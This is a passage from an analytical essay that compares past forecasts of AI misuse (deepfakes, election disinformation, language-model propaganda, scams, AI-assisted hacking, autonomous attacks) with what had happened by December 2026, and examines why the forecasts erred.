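|---|---|---|
| Face-swap and talking-head video of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
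| Cloned or synthetic voices | 111 | 28.5% |
| NCII made by the victim's peers | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes that people pass around on messaging apps | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live calls and streams | 0 | 0% |

Almost all of the voice papers tested detectors on finished recordings, which is little help to someone in the middle of a phone call.

Nobody labelled a sample of the papers by hand, so the program's error rate is unknown. Raza did build in a precaution: when a paper tied between two categories, the program chose the one with fewer papers, which works against her argument. It also marked 7.8% of the 438 papers, about 34, as low-confidence. If all 34 had been in the public-figure group by mistake, that group would still have 242 of the 389, or 62%. (Raza's own worst case is roughly half.)

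A bigger problem is that the "public figure" category includes papers that mainly use the standard face-swap collections, and one of these, from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, shows paid actors. The 71% is therefore better evidence that researchers studied face swaps than that they were thinking about politicians. Raza's searches also found few papers from conferences on security and human-computer interaction, where work on the abuse of private people is more likely to appear. But she found only one paper on peer-made NCII, so her searches would have to have missed a great many to change the overall conclusion.

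Raza thinks researchers know about the neglected harms but have practical reasons to avoid them. Reviewers can easily compare a new detector with older ones if it is tested on a familiar dataset, and 10 of the 13 most cited test sets contain manipulated faces. Researchers can't share collections of non-consensual intimate images as they share face swaps, and phone companies and police hold the recordings of scam calls. A fake of a head of state also brings headlines, hearings and calls for research proposals, while thousands of private cases end up in an annual report. The shortage of data would have mattered even if every forecast had been right, so the count can't show that bad forecasts alone misdirected researchers.

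One objection to her argument is that a detector good enough for the hardest celebrity fakes will also catch cruder ones. Raza looked for papers that had trained a detector on the standard face collections and tested it on NCII, live phone audio or messaging apps, and found none. The objection is therefore untested, though detectors often lose accuracy even when tested on a different face collection from the one they were trained on.

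Others would give up on detection and have cameras and software attach proof of where a file came from. Raza replies that such proof can't tell a parent whether the voice on the phone is really their daughter's. Some people consider scams and school abuse social problems, and she responds that the tools greatly increased the scale of both. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that better detectors would reduce them. The measures with the clearest effects so far, such as South Korea's new law and the loss of a service provider that closed MrDeepFakes, didn't depend on detection.

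She takes most seriously the objection that the election catastrophe may still come, perhaps in 2028. She accepts that it may, and argues only that a possible future harm doesn't justify neglecting larger present ones. (She also rejects the idea that detection research deterred the fakes.)

### Why alarm about elections lasted

Simon and Altay's first explanation for why so many people expected AI to upend elections is technological determinism, the belief that technology is one of the main forces changing society and that nobody can stop it. The psychologist Amy Orben describes a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which people overreact to each new technology. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the early example of photo retouching, which caused similar worries more than a century ago. A 1912 bill in Congress, which died in the Senate, would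 have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent.

Simon and Altay then list more specific pressures. Technology companies benefit when people think their products are powerful, even dangerously so. Journalists and officials treat computer scientists as authorities on how voters behave. Bold claims get more attention than careful ones, and politicians can talk about AI to avoid harder subjects. Some people want to act before a technology becomes too entrenched to change, and others have seen digital tools damage democracy in their own countries.

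All of this is plausible, but it explains why people were alarmed, not why their forecasts were wrong. Companies, journalists and politicians had much the same incentives when they talked about fraud and sexual abuse, where alarm was justified. Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance of a disastrous election deepfake can also reasonably want rules in place early.

The point about expertise comes closest to explaining why the forecasts were wrong. Computer scientists can judge how soon a cloned voice will sound real, but it was political scientists who had evidence that campaigns change few votes. This fits the record, since predictions about the quality of fakes were more accurate than predictions about their effect on elections. But lawyers and officials also made many of the election warnings, and even people who followed elections closely were surprised. Simon and Altay quote an expert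 working group on the 2024 elections whose members all admitted on their last call that they had expected generative AI to play a bigger role.

### Four possible causes

The record suggests four more specific explanations:

- Forecasters watched the cost of making a fake, when the hard part was getting people to see it.
- They pictured famous victims.
- They expected single dramatic events and overlooked large numbers of small ones.
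- They underrated harms that don't need a large audience to believe anything.

The explanation about cost can be written as a fraction. If a campaign spends P on making a fake and D on getting people to see it, a tool that makes production free saves

P / (P + D)

AI should matter most where delivery is cheap, as it is for scam calls and school group chats, or where the user already has an audience, as the American campaigns of 2026 did, because free production then saves a larger share of the total cost. Suppose a forger needs $9,700 of advertising to reach enough voters, and an editor would charge $300 to make the fake, about the most that Kapoor and Narayanan thought any of the 2024 fakes would have cost without AI. Making it for free saves the forger 3%. A scammer who would have paid a voice actor $300, plus a dollar for the phone call, saves more than 99%.

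In *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI lowers costs for people who spread disinformation but gives them no new abilities. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) found only one earlier public attempt to model the costs and trade-offs for propagandists deciding whether to use AI, and that attempt was mainly about fake video and audio. Chesney and Citron wrote at length about how lies spread online, but they mistakenly expected a shocking fake to reach its audience without much help.

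The idea that forecasters pictured famous victims fits Deeptrace's count and much of the detection research, but it fits the lawyers Chesney and Citron less well, because they also described private victims.

They did favour dramatic events, such as a fake missile alert or a riot, and nothing on that scale had happened by December 2026. Bateman, who expected more harm to individuals and businesses than to whole markets, has a better record. But he is only one forecaster, and he wrote two years later.

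The explanation about belief fits fake nudes and scams. But Chesney and Citron wrote at length about the liar's dividend, so they didn't overlook every harm of this kind.

The explanations are hard to separate because the same cases support several of them. When a boy posts a fake nude of a classmate in a group chat, the image is easy to share, the victim is not famous, the event is too small for the news, and nobody has to be fooled. Forecasts about other kinds of AI misuse offer a better test of these explanations.

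### Machine-written falsehoods

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text with plausible new paragraphs, and declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing as possible misuses. It focused on production, warning that programs like GPT-2, together with tools for faking images and sound, were "reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns".

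The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model partly because fake media had "never been so easy to generate". MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that others in the field thought the decision was a publicity stunt.

OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November. By then, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and people in a Cornell University survey had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though the company admitted it couldn't see every threat. Offenders could get the model and misuse it, but hardly any seemed interested. OpenAI also correctly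 predicted that misuse would become more likely as machine-written text became more reliable and coherent.

The same fear returned in February 2023, when Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers and somebody leaked it about a week later. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a wave of disinformation or spam would follow. Similar models had been available for years, they wrote, and they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study, though plenty of students had used them to cheat. They proposed that if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months, people should reconsider the size of the risk.

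They had missed some early signs. In January 2023 the security company Check Point described posts on criminal forums in which people said they had used ChatGPT to write malicious software. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley warned Meta in a letter (US Senate, 2023) that LLaMA could help with spam, fraud, malware and harassment, but they didn't mention elections. The senators pointed out that LLaMA would write a note in which a supposed son asked for money, while ChatGPT refused.

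By 2026, propagandists were using language models routinely. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. Such reports show that propagandists have adopted AI, but not that it helped them persuade anyone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that AI-made content did not seem decisive on its own. The popularity of the accounts that posted it probably mattered more.

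Some operators have put their effort into looking respectable. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts promoting a supposed community of experts in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published that October, describes an Iranian operation with invented journalists and a Russian one with a front research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The Russians used ChatGPT for other tasks, including forging leaked documents. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them, while the Iranians' AI-written comments drew little attention.

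The idea that distribution is the main constraint therefore holds up well for propaganda. Lawfare argues that the greater danger has turned out to be chatbots absorbing and repeating propaganda. OpenAI's 2019 list didn't include this, though it allowed for unanticipated uses.

Scams fit the idea less well. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reports that criminals now use chatbots in romance scams and fake legal services, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes their use in deceptive job offers. Distribution still matters, since OpenAI thought targeted advertising was a key reason people responded to one romance scam.

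But a scammer also has to pay for labour, because somebody must talk to each person who replies. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a classic argument that spammers deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible people answer. That makes sense when conversation is expensive. If a victim who pays is worth G, a conversation costs c, and a share q of the people who reply will eventually pay, replying is worthwhile when

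q × G > c

Suppose, for illustration, that a scammer gains $2,000 from each victim and spends $40 on each person targeted. At least one person in 50 must pay for the scam to break even. If a chatbot reduces the cost per person to $2, one in 1,000 is enough, so the scammer can afford to pursue much more sceptical people. Production cost matters here because the scammer has to produce a conversation that may last for weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this when they wrote that personalised conversation, rather than cheap messages, was probably the greatest threat from language models in both fraud and disinformation.

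None of this shows how much harm LLaMA did. OpenAI can inspect accounts on its own service, but nobody can watch what people do with a model they have downloaded. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that offenders may use several models in one operation, so even a good report may cover only part of the operation.

### Hacking and physical attacks

Brundage and colleagues included fake video among many scenarios, most of them about computer security or physical violence. They said that the scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", and that some might never happen even if they became possible. Elsewhere they were more definite, expecting AI-enabled attacks to be more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace, and criminals and governments to follow what well-meaning researchers had already demonstrated.

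"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in February 2018, again argued mainly from labour. A fraudster can send a few carefully tailored messages or a huge number of generic ones, and AI would reduce the labour needed to tailor them all. The report identified no publicly documented AI-based attack at the time, but described one as likely soon.

To show that other experts agreed, they cited a survey from the Black Hat security conference, in which 62% of respondents supposedly believed that AI would be used for attacks within 12 months. The original source, Cylance's *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017), provides weaker evidence. Cylance surveyed 100 people at the conference and, in its fuller description of the result, reported that 62% saw a "high possibility" that hackers could use AI offensively. This figure is the share of respondents who thought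 an attack quite likely, not the probability of one, so giving it a Brier score would be a mistake. Even if the 100 had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 9.5 percentage points.

Cylance also had a commercial interest. It sold AI-based protection, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosec Pros* notes, and its write-up concluded that companies would need smarter defences. This is the clearest example here of the self-serving claims that Simon and Altay describe, though such claims can still be correct.

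The survey's 12 months ended in the summer of 2018 without a well-documented attack. Brundage and colleagues had pointed out that it might be impossible to tell AI's work from a human's or from simple automation, so an early case could have gone unnoticed. The first good evidence came with the ChatGPT forum posts of January 2023, which showed people experimenting rather than a wave of attacks. The posts appeared about four and a half years after the survey's deadline and one month before Brundage and colleagues' five-year forecast period ended.

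Criminals and government hackers then began using AI widely, at first mostly to speed up familiar work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes hacking that followed well-known patterns. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) reports that attackers were adding AI to their existing tools rather than designing new methods around it. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking operations more effective, but that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027.

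In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic said that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. This was close to the automated hacking that Brundage and colleagues had described, but it came almost three years after the period their forecast covered. Models have improved a great deal since then, so reports from 2025 are a poor guide to what hackers could do by late 2026.

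None of the four explanations accounts for this delay. Hackers don't need to win an audience or make the public believe anything, and Brundage and colleagues put these attacks first rather than neglecting them. The victims they imagined included tens of millions of people with old phones and an office worker who opens an infected brochure. The attacks were delayed because the language models of 2018 weren't capable enough to do the work.

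The physical scenarios have fared worse. In one, assassins hide a bomb in an office cleaning robot, which recognises a finance minister and drives towards her. Others involved swarms of drones and self-driving cars carrying explosives. No attack like the one on the minister was publicly known by December 2026.

In August 2018, six months after the scenarios appeared, two drones carrying explosives blew up near President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela during a speech, but people were flying them by remote control. By 2024, some drones in the war in Ukraine could follow a target without a pilot. Those drones belonged to armies, while Brundage and colleagues had been particularly worried about small groups and lone attackers.

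### Where the pattern holds

| Forecast | Record by December 2026 | Was distribution the constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019: language models could mass-produce misleading news | Propagandists use them, with little sign of mass persuasion | Yes |
| Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023: less malicious use than people assume | Right so far about disinformation, too low for scams | Only for disinformation |
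| US Senate, 2023: LLaMA could help spammers and fraudsters | Scammers use chatbots, but LLaMA's share is unknown | Partly |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018: criminals and states will use AI for hacking | Happened, mostly after their five years | No, capability was |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018: terrorists could use autonomous robots | No known attack like the one on the minister | No |

The cost explanation fits forecasts about propaganda, in text as well as on video, but not forecasts about AI misuse in general. The other explanations fit fewer cases, because they don't account for the forecast about GPT-2. That forecast also overshot, although nobody who worried about GPT-2 was thinking mainly of famous victims, and the fear was of huge numbers of small falsehoods rather than one dramatic event.

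Another possible explanation, which also covers the drones, is that forecasters compared a new tool with having no tool, while offenders compared it with what they already used. Propagandists had human writers and ordinary video editing, and drone attackers had remote controls. By contrast, a 13-year-old who wanted a fake nude of a classmate had no easy way to make one before nudify apps, and few scammers could imitate a stranger's daughter. But this explanation doesn't fit the American campaigns in 2026 that had actors and editors and still switched to AI because it was cheaper. It is also easy to fit an explanation to known results, so this one needs testing on forecasts whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

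Five forecasts is a very small sample. A worthless explanation that had a 50% chance of fitting each forecast would still fit at least four of the five 19% of the time. The five also aren't independent. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote both *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and the GPT-2 announcement. Rebecca Crootof, who bet on a political deepfake in 2018, co-wrote the first and commented on a draft of the second.
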